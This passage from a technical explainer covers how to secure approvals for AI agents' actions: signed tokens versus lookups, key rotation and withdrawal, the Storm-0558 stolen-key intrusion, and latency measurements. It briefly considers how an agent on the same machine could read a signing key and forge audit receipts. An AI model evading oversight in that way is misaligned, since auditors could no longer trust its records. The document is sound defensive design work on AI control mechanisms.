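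Fenoglio, Gjoreski and colleagues (2026), in *WebAgents*, use a similar list for agent programs that users download from websites. The publisher signs the program, and the user's software keeps a list of which publishers' keys it accepts and for what. The software checks this list again immediately before the program runs, so a change takes effect even if the user approved the program earlier. In tests, the system blocked all 716 deliberate violations of its rules and accepted all 295 legitimate cases. However, Fenoglio and colleagues assume that the user's software is trustworthy.

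### Why a key inside the object proves nothing

The executor has to get the gate's public key from somewhere other than the record, because an attacker can sign a false refund with their own private key and attach the matching public key to the record.

*CATP* (Zhou, 2026) applies this rule to signed receipts for coding agents' actions. CATP runs before each tool call in Claude Code and Codex, and records the policy, the proposed action and the decision before it allows the call. It can later issue a signed receipt that an auditor checks offline. The receipt identifies the signing key by a hash, but the auditor must already have the trusted public key.

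In tests, the verifier rejected a genuine receipt when Zhou supplied the wrong public key. Zhou also signed receipts that contradicted the log entries they cited. The first version of the verifier accepted five such receipts, which misstated the decision, tool, reason, matching rule or time. After Zhou added the missing comparisons, the verifier gave the right answer in all 13 test cases.

These tests show that a receipt with a valid signature from the right key can still be wrong. They don't show how well CATP resists forgery, since Zhou held the signing key throughout. They also don't show that an agent performed the recorded action. Zhou assumes that the host and the CATP program are sound and that the key is kept secure. If an agent on the same machine could read the key, it could presumably sign false receipts itself, and the objection would hold.

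A further test showed that information can be lost before anything is signed. CATP's Codex adapter joined a command's arguments with spaces, so the single argument `a b` and the two arguments `a` and `b` gave the same hash, even though the commands produced different output. Even careful handling of the key would not reveal the difference. Zhou is the paper's only author, and the paper has not been peer reviewed.

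### Published key sets

The shop can copy the gate's public key into one or two executors by hand. If there are more executors, it can publish a key set, which is a file at a fixed web address that lists the gate's current public keys by name. The executors download the file and keep a copy for a while.

Microsoft's *ADR 0007* (2026) proposes this for agents that belong to different organisations. By default, a verifier would use key sets only from addresses that its operator has approved. It would keep its copy of each key set for five minutes, and agents' tokens would last 15 minutes. Trust in the keys then depends on the web address. Microsoft acknowledges that someone who hijacks the domain or compromises an authority that issues web certificates could defeat the scheme.

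Knowing whose agent is calling also does not establish which organisation's rules apply to the call. Microsoft's *ADR 0008* (2026) addresses that problem separately. In June 2026, Microsoft's *Architecture Decision Records* listed Ed25519 as accepted, but the key sets and the enclave keystore as proposals under review.

### Replacing a key on schedule

The shop replaces keys regularly so that a stolen one doesn't work forever. The old and new keys have to overlap, because some executors still have an old copy of the key set and some approvals still carry a signature from the old key.

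Suppose approvals last five minutes, executors keep the key set for up to an hour, and the shop wants to replace `gate-key-7` with `gate-key-8`:

| Time | What happens | Why not earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The shop adds key 8 to the key set, and the gate continues to sign with key 7 | |
| 10:00 | The gate starts signing with key 8 | An executor that downloaded the set just before 09:00 may use that copy until 10:00 |
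| 10:05 | The shop removes key 7 from the set | The last approval signed with key 7 expires at 10:05 |
| 11:05 | No executor accepts key 7 any longer | An executor that downloaded the set just before 10:05 may use that copy until 11:05 |

In general:

```
switch to new key   =  publication + cache time
remove old key      =  switch + approval lifetime
end of old key      =  removal + cache time
```

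The shop should add a few minutes at each step for slow downloads and inaccurate clocks. It can destroy the old private key once the gate has switched.

If the gate switched at 09:00 instead, some executors would reject genuine refunds for up to an hour. An executor can avoid this by downloading the set again when it sees an unfamiliar key name. It should limit how often it does this, because an attacker could trigger repeated downloads by sending invented names.

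Microsoft's proposal describes rotation only as adding a new key and removing the old one. With the proposal's shorter times, the same calculation gives 25 minutes (5 + 15 + 5), compared with just over two hours for the shop.

### Withdrawing a stolen key

An emergency leaves no time for an overlap. Suppose the shop learns at 09:30 that someone has copied `gate-key-7` and immediately removes it from the key set. An executor that downloaded the set at 09:29 will accept the thief's approvals until 10:29. The five-minute lifetime doesn't help, because the thief can keep signing new approvals with new expiry times. Short lifetimes mainly limit the use of a stolen token, though Microsoft counts short-lived tokens among its protections against a compromised key.

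The shop can shorten the hour by telling every executor to discard its copy, if it can reach them all. Microsoft also proposes a small list of withdrawn keys, which verifiers would consult each time they check a token. But Microsoft expects them to cache this list too, so the delay depends on how long they keep it. The executor also needs a rule for when it can't download the list. If it accepts tokens anyway, a thief who can block the download can keep using the stolen key.

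Withdrawing the key also stops genuine refunds until the executors receive a new public key. The shop can prepare by publishing a spare public key and storing the matching private key offline.

### Keeping old public keys

An auditor who examines last year's refunds needs the public keys from that year. The shop should archive each public key with the dates it was in use and, if the matching private key was stolen, the date of the theft. The executor must not use this archive to approve new payments.

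Stealing the key also weakens records signed before the theft, because the thief can backdate a new record and sign it. The auditor then needs other evidence that a record existed before the theft, such as a copy of the log held by someone else. CATP can produce checkpoints for this purpose, each a short value computed from every log entry so far. In Zhou's test, an auditor with a checkpoint from entry 400 of a 600-entry log could tell when someone had cut the log to 350 entries, but not when they had cut it to 550. For the shop, a checkpoint that an outsider stored before the theft would likewise cover only the approvals logged by the time the checkpoint was made.

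### The Storm-0558 intrusion

A single stolen signing key can do a lot of damage. *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board, describes how Storm-0558, a group that investigators link to China, used a key stolen from Microsoft to read email at 22 organisations and in more than 500 individuals' accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and the attackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

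The attackers had a private key that Microsoft had created in 2016 to sign login tokens for consumer accounts. They used it to make their own tokens, which Microsoft's mail servers accepted. Several failures made this possible:

- **The key was too old.** Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021. It changed consumer keys by hand, and stopped doing so altogether in 2021 after the process contributed to a major outage. No automatic alert warned its staff about old keys.
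- **The key worked outside its scope.** A consumer key should never have opened a company's or a government department's mail. In 2018, Microsoft began to publish consumer and enterprise keys at one shared address. According to Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023), its software library checked a token's signature but not whether the key was valid for that kind of account. The mail developers assumed that the library did both.
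- **Microsoft didn't notice the forgeries.** The State Department found the intrusion through an alert it had written for a log of mailbox access, which was available only with a premium licence.

The shop's executor would repeat the second failure if it accepted any key in the shop's key set, including one meant for signing discount codes. The `may approve` line in the executor's settings prevents this if the code enforces it.

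Microsoft invalidated the key in late June 2023 and had to clear data that other systems had cached. The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had continued to rotate keys, automated the process or set up alerts. The attackers might still have stolen a newer key, since nobody has established how they got this one.

In September 2023, Microsoft said the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails. In March 2024, Microsoft corrected this, saying it had found no crash dump containing the key. Its leading hypothesis was still that operational errors had let the key leave the secure environment, and that the attackers had then reached it through an engineer's account. By the end of the board's review, Microsoft had considered 46 hypotheses and proved none, and it was still unclear whether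 the attackers had taken other keys. The board considered the uncertainty about how the key was taken far more serious than the loss itself, because Microsoft couldn't know whether it had fixed the weakness the attackers used.

### Short-lived identities for programs

Microsoft's outage is a reminder that people stop rotating keys when rotation is risky and manual. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard that lets software rotate them. A local service identifies the program requesting a certificate, for example by its user account, and issues one containing the program's name, such as `refund-gate`. Microsoft chose SPIFFE over a custom form of mutual TLS in one of its projects for governing agents, partly because SPIFFE's certificates last one hour and renew automatically. Dantuluri and Sundi compare nine standards and designs, and judge SPIFFE the only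 one that fully provides automatic key rotation.

A copy of the gate's key would then work for at most an hour, but an attacker who stayed inside the gate could keep obtaining new keys.

The executor doesn't need to know each hourly key, because it trusts the authority that issues the certificates. But the authority has a longer-lived key, and whoever controls that key can give another program the name `refund-gate`. The critic is right that trust has moved again, this time to a system that issues identities and does little else. The shop can isolate that system more easily than a gate that handles customers' refunds all day.

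The executor still needs its own rule about what `refund-gate` may approve. If the gate also signed approvals with these hourly keys, the shop would have to archive 24 certificates a day for its auditors.

### The burden compared with a lookup

With an opaque reference, the shop has no approval key to rotate or archive. It still has to manage the two services' TLS keys and certificates, and the certificate authority behind them, though SPIFFE can automate much of this. Replacing a service's TLS key is also simpler than replacing an approval key, because the gate presents its current certificate whenever the executor connects.

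A thief who steals the gate's TLS key must also divert the executor's connection to answer its lookups, whereas one who steals a signing key can create approvals anywhere and needs only a way to deliver them to the executor. The shop can also find and delete false approvals in the gate's database, but a forged signature leaves no record at the gate.

A signing key is worth maintaining when verifiers can't easily share the gate's records. Sophos, a security company, explains in an article about Storm-0558 that signed tokens let servers on different networks check a login without sharing and updating a list of valid tokens. The shop would gain little from this because it has one gate and one executor that are usually online together, and looking up the gate's records is probably less work.

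If the shop does sign, it can recover some of the lookup's ability to expose forgeries by having the gate log every nonce it issues and comparing that log with the executor's payments. A nightly comparison would find a forged refund only after the money had gone. To stop the refund, the executor would have to look up each nonce in the gate's log before paying.

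## What signing and checking cost

Published figures for the time taken to authorise an agent's action range from under 1 millisecond (ms) to more than 50 ms, mostly because they cover different work. A figure may cover a single step, such as verifying the signature, or everything from applying the gate's rules to saving the nonce in a database that must survive a crash.

### Signatures and canonical form

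Signing and verifying are among the fastest steps. The speed table for lib25519 (2026), a software library for Ed25519, also includes OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library. On AMD's Zen 4 design from 2022, OpenSSL needs about 111,000 processor cycles to sign a short message and 379,000 to verify it. At 4 billion cycles a second, that is 0.03 ms and 0.09 ms, so one processor core could verify about 10,500 refund approvals a second. lib25519 takes about a third as long.

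These counts don't include decoding a stored private key. On an Intel processor, decoding took OpenSSL about as long as signing, so a gate that reloads its key for every refund takes roughly twice as long to sign each one.

A MAC is faster still. CodSpeed, a service that tracks software performance, lists 0.012 ms for HMAC-SHA-256, a common MAC, on a 32-byte input, and 0.14 and 0.23 ms for two Ed25519 verifications. These times come from a simulated processor and different libraries, so the MAC is only roughly 12 to 20 times faster. For the shop, the difference is a fraction of a millisecond per refund, which is too small to affect the choice between a MAC and a signature.

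In *An Empirical Evaluation of Signing and Verification Performance of Verifiable Credential Formats*, Fujie and Suzuki (2026) measured the time taken to issue signed digital credentials with 20 fields and to verify five of those fields. With Ed25519 on a cloud machine, issuing took a median of 0.147 ms and verifying 0.141 ms. Verification took 0.095 ms on a fast Apple desktop and 0.42 ms on a low-power Intel Celeron. These times exclude finding the issuer's key, checking whether the credential has been withdrawn, and sending the data.

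In the same study, canonicalisation added little to verification time. The fastest Ed25519 format doesn't need it. When Fujie and Suzuki used the JSON Canonicalization Scheme in another format, verification time was within 5% of the fastest format's on three machines and within 12% on the fourth. The shop can therefore ignore the extra time.

Another canonicalisation method, which first converts the data into a graph, raised verification time on the cloud machine to 0.212 ms. It can also take exponentially longer on data designed to be difficult, and the libraries in the study set no limit on this by default. The verifier must canonicalise a record before checking its signature, so an attacker could keep the verifier busy with a record that has no valid signature.

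### Rules, database writes and network trips

The gate's rules can cost much more than its cryptography. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) describes a program that checks an agent's proposed actions before they run. In 10,000 simulated runs, it added a median of 12.4 ms:

| Step | Median time |
|---|---|
| Applying the policy | 6.8 ms |
| Checking that the action is consistent with the system's state | 2.3 ms |
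| Fetching context | 2.1 ms |
| Hashing and writing the log | 1.2 ms |

A durable write is slow because the program has to wait for the disk to confirm it. In Wang's ZeroGate tests, the final check took a median of about 7 ms when the signed pass was ready in advance. The check rebuilds the action, verifies the signature, and saves the nonce and a receipt. Verifying a signature takes about 0.1 ms, so the database writes probably take most of the remaining time. The gate process makes these writes one at a time, which would limit it to roughly 150 approvals a second.

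A network request can take longer than all the other steps combined. *xChk* (2026) reports timings for an identity service. Verifying an HMAC-SHA-256 tag locally took a median of 0.014 ms, while downloading the service's public keys over the public internet took 161 ms. The download time includes setting up the TLS connection, so a nearby server or a connection that stays open would be faster.

### What three published figures include

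Donno and colleagues report a median of 5.11 ms for the full version of their reimbursement system. They ran it 100 times at each of four levels of protection:

| Protection | Median time | Message size |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 ms | 513 bytes |
| Signed information about the caller | 1.09 ms | 996 bytes |
| The same, plus authorisation evidence with a MAC | 3.00 ms | 2,893 bytes |
| The same, plus a signature on each request | 5.11 ms | 3,870 bytes |

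The authorisation evidence adds 1.9 ms, although a MAC takes only about 0.01 ms. Most of the added time probably goes on building, converting and hashing the data in Python. The measurements exclude the network, TLS, permanent storage and communication between processes, so a real deployment would be slower.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* reports that CommitGate takes 0.17 to 0.63 ms longer at admission, the first check of a request, than a simpler program that receives the same evidence and enforces the same policy. This range covers only the time added by CommitGate's design, so the increase would be larger for a system that has no authorisation check today.

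The complete path took 47 to 57 ms. It includes requests between services, issuing a short-lived permit, and using up that permit as the service makes the change. In one desktop run, admission took about 5 ms, while issuing and using the permit, which both update a database, took about 30 ms each. Verifying the claims took far less time, from 0.015 ms for three claims to 0.265 ms for 66.

Uchibeke's median of 53 ms for the Open Agent Passport comes from 1,000 requests to the hosted policy checker. It covers processing on the server and leaves out the request's journey to and from the agent. The approximate breakdown is:

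- 20 ms to look up the agent's passport
- 15 ms to apply the policy
- 10 ms to sign the decision
- 8 ms to handle the web request

Signing takes 10 ms here, over 300 times as long as OpenSSL's Ed25519 operation on Zen 4, so that time presumably includes other work. Writing the audit log takes another 9 ms but happens after the decision, so the agent doesn't wait for it.

The version that runs on the customer's machine took 174 ms, which Uchibeke attributes to starting a separate Python program for each check. With a network delay like the one in the *xChk* test, the hosted version would probably take longer, so this result doesn't show that the hosted version is faster in practice.

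The three studies can't be ranked by speed. Donno and colleagues used a Windows computer with no network, CommitGate ran on an Apple desktop and on cloud machines with databases, and Uchibeke measured a commercial service. Their timings also started and ended at different points.

### Approving an action early

A system can shorten the wait just before an action by approving the action in advance. Wang tested this with the 4,800 uploads to Azure. For half of them, approval was on demand: a worker (a task that handles one upload at a time) picked up an upload and then requested approval. For the other half, the system approved uploads in batches of 160, each before any worker started on it.

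Wang used two clocks. The first ran from the moment a worker picked up an upload until the gate let it proceed. The second ran from the start of the approval until the storage service had confirmed the upload. The table gives the 95th percentile for the first clock, meaning that 95% of uploads took no longer, and the mean for the second:

| Workers | Final wait, on demand | Final wait, in advance | Whole process, on demand | Whole process, in advance |
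|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0 ms | 11.4 ms | 53 ms | 4,257 ms |
| 8 | 45.4 ms | 10.3 ms | 131 ms | 1,577 ms |
| 32 | 334.0 ms | 9.8 ms | 484 ms | 2,013 ms |

Approving early shortened the final wait but made the whole process much longer. In one upload that Wang traces, the review took 7 ms, and the upload then spent 1,162 ms mostly waiting for the rest of the batch. The final check took 7 ms, the upload itself 103 ms and the confirmation 16 ms.

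The amount of work didn't fall, because the approval service still reviewed and signed every upload separately, and the gate still verified every signature and recorded every nonce. Part of the large improvement with 32 workers came from the timing of requests, since workers that all ask for approval at once compete for the same service. Preparing approvals for actions that never happen increases the total work.

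Early approval helps when something else already causes a delay. If the shop pays its approved refunds every evening, the gate can sign them in the afternoon without delaying any payments. But the approvals must stay valid for hours, which leaves more time for one to become outdated. Early approval doesn't help a customer who is talking to the agent, because the gate can't approve an 80-euro refund until the model has proposed it.

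### Twenty calls in a row

Small delays add up when an agent makes many calls one after another. For 20 calls, multiplying the published medians gives a rough budget:

| Work for each call | One call | 20 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Verifying an Ed25519 credential (Fujie and Suzuki) | 0.14 ms | 0.003 s |
| The full protection in Donno and colleagues' system | 5.11 ms | 0.10 s |
| All checks in *Sovereign Agentic Loops* | 12.4 ms | 0.25 s |
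| A hosted Open Agent Passport decision, without the network | 53 ms | 1.06 s |
| Downloading public keys every time (*xChk*) | 161 ms | 3.2 s |

Uchibeke estimates that a tool typically takes between 200 ms and several seconds to run. At 200 ms each, the 20 tools would take 4 seconds, not counting the model's response time. Donno and colleagues' checks would add about 2.5% to those 4 seconds, and the hosted passport decisions about 26%. If each tool took 2 seconds, the passport decisions would add less than 3%.

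The medians don't show how long the slower calls take. In Donno and colleagues' full system, the 95th percentile was 13.2 ms. If delays are independent, there is about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one of 20 calls takes longer than that, but a few calls of that length would hardly be noticeable in a task that lasts several seconds.

### Larger messages

An HMAC-SHA-256 tag is only 32 bytes and an Ed25519 signature only 64, so most of the bytes that Donno and colleagues' protections added to each message were data accompanying the tag or signature.

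A chain of approvals grows with every step. *HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) describes a format that records how authority passed from a person through a series of agents. Dalugoda puts a ten-step chain at 4 to 8 kilobytes and its verification time at under 2 ms. Services on a fast network can easily send a chain of this size, but it may exceed a web server's header size limit.

Size matters more if the approval passes through the model's context. The shop then pays for the model to read and reproduce the whole record, and one wrong character makes a genuine approval fail. An opaque reference is cheaper to pass along and easier to copy correctly.

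### Code, outages and refused refunds

Engineering time may be the largest burden. CommitGate's core is 227 lines and did not change across several systems, but each of three test services needed another 90 to 101 lines, and the LangChain integration needed 187 lines. Someone has to review this code whenever a tool gains a new argument. Much of this work remains if the shop replaces the signature with a lookup, because the executor still has to carry out exactly the approved action.

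Signing adds another way for refunds to stop. If the executor restarts while the server that publishes the public keys is down, it may have no key to check signatures with and must refuse every approval, even though the gate is working. Keeping the last key set on disk avoids this, but the executor must still enforce the copy's maximum age.

A strict check can also refuse legitimate actions. In one CommitGate test, 16 workers tried to change the same record at once, each with a permit tied to its current version. The first change created a new version, so the other 15 permits no longer matched and only 6.25% of the attempts succeeded. When the workers changed different records and the permits lasted 10 seconds, every attempt succeeded. The shop would see similar refusals if it tied many approvals to one shared record, such as the day's refund total.

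Short lifetimes caused refusals for a different reason, which was the delay between issuing a permit and using it. In the heavily loaded test where almost all 100 ms permits expired, a single program ran all 16 workers and the median delay was 342 ms. When each worker had its own process, the delay fell to about 21 ms and 95.5% of attempts on separate records succeeded. The shop should therefore measure this delay under load before choosing an expiry time.

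Wang's checker refused none of 100 legitimate requests in a separate test. However, all 100 came from five templates that Wang had written, so the result is weak evidence of how often the checker would refuse legitimate requests in real use.

### When a lookup is cheaper

With an opaque reference, the executor contacts the gate for every approval. With signatures, it can download the public key once and check later approvals by itself. Suppose a trip to the gate takes *L*, whether the executor is looking up an approval or downloading the key, and signing and verifying together take *V*. For *n* approvals, signing saves:

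```
time saved = n × L − (L + n × V)
           = (n − 1) × L − n × V
```

*V* is about 0.29 ms, based on Fujie and Suzuki's figures. With *xChk*'s 161 ms for *L*, signing saves about 3 seconds over 20 approvals. If the gate is in the same data centre and a trip takes 3 ms, signing saves only about 0.05 seconds. The formula leaves out the database write that prevents reuse, because both designs need it.

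A lookup therefore takes less work overall than signing when the gate is close and usually online, and when few components need to check its approvals. Each refund takes a few milliseconds longer, but the shop doesn't have to maintain an approval key. A lookup also takes less work when the executor has to contact the gate anyway, for instance to check for withdrawn approvals, because the gate can return the approval in the same reply.

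Signing is more efficient when the gate is far away, many verifiers make frequent checks, or an outage at the gate would stop valuable work. But if the executor has to consult a distant database before each payment, that lookup uses up most of the time saved.
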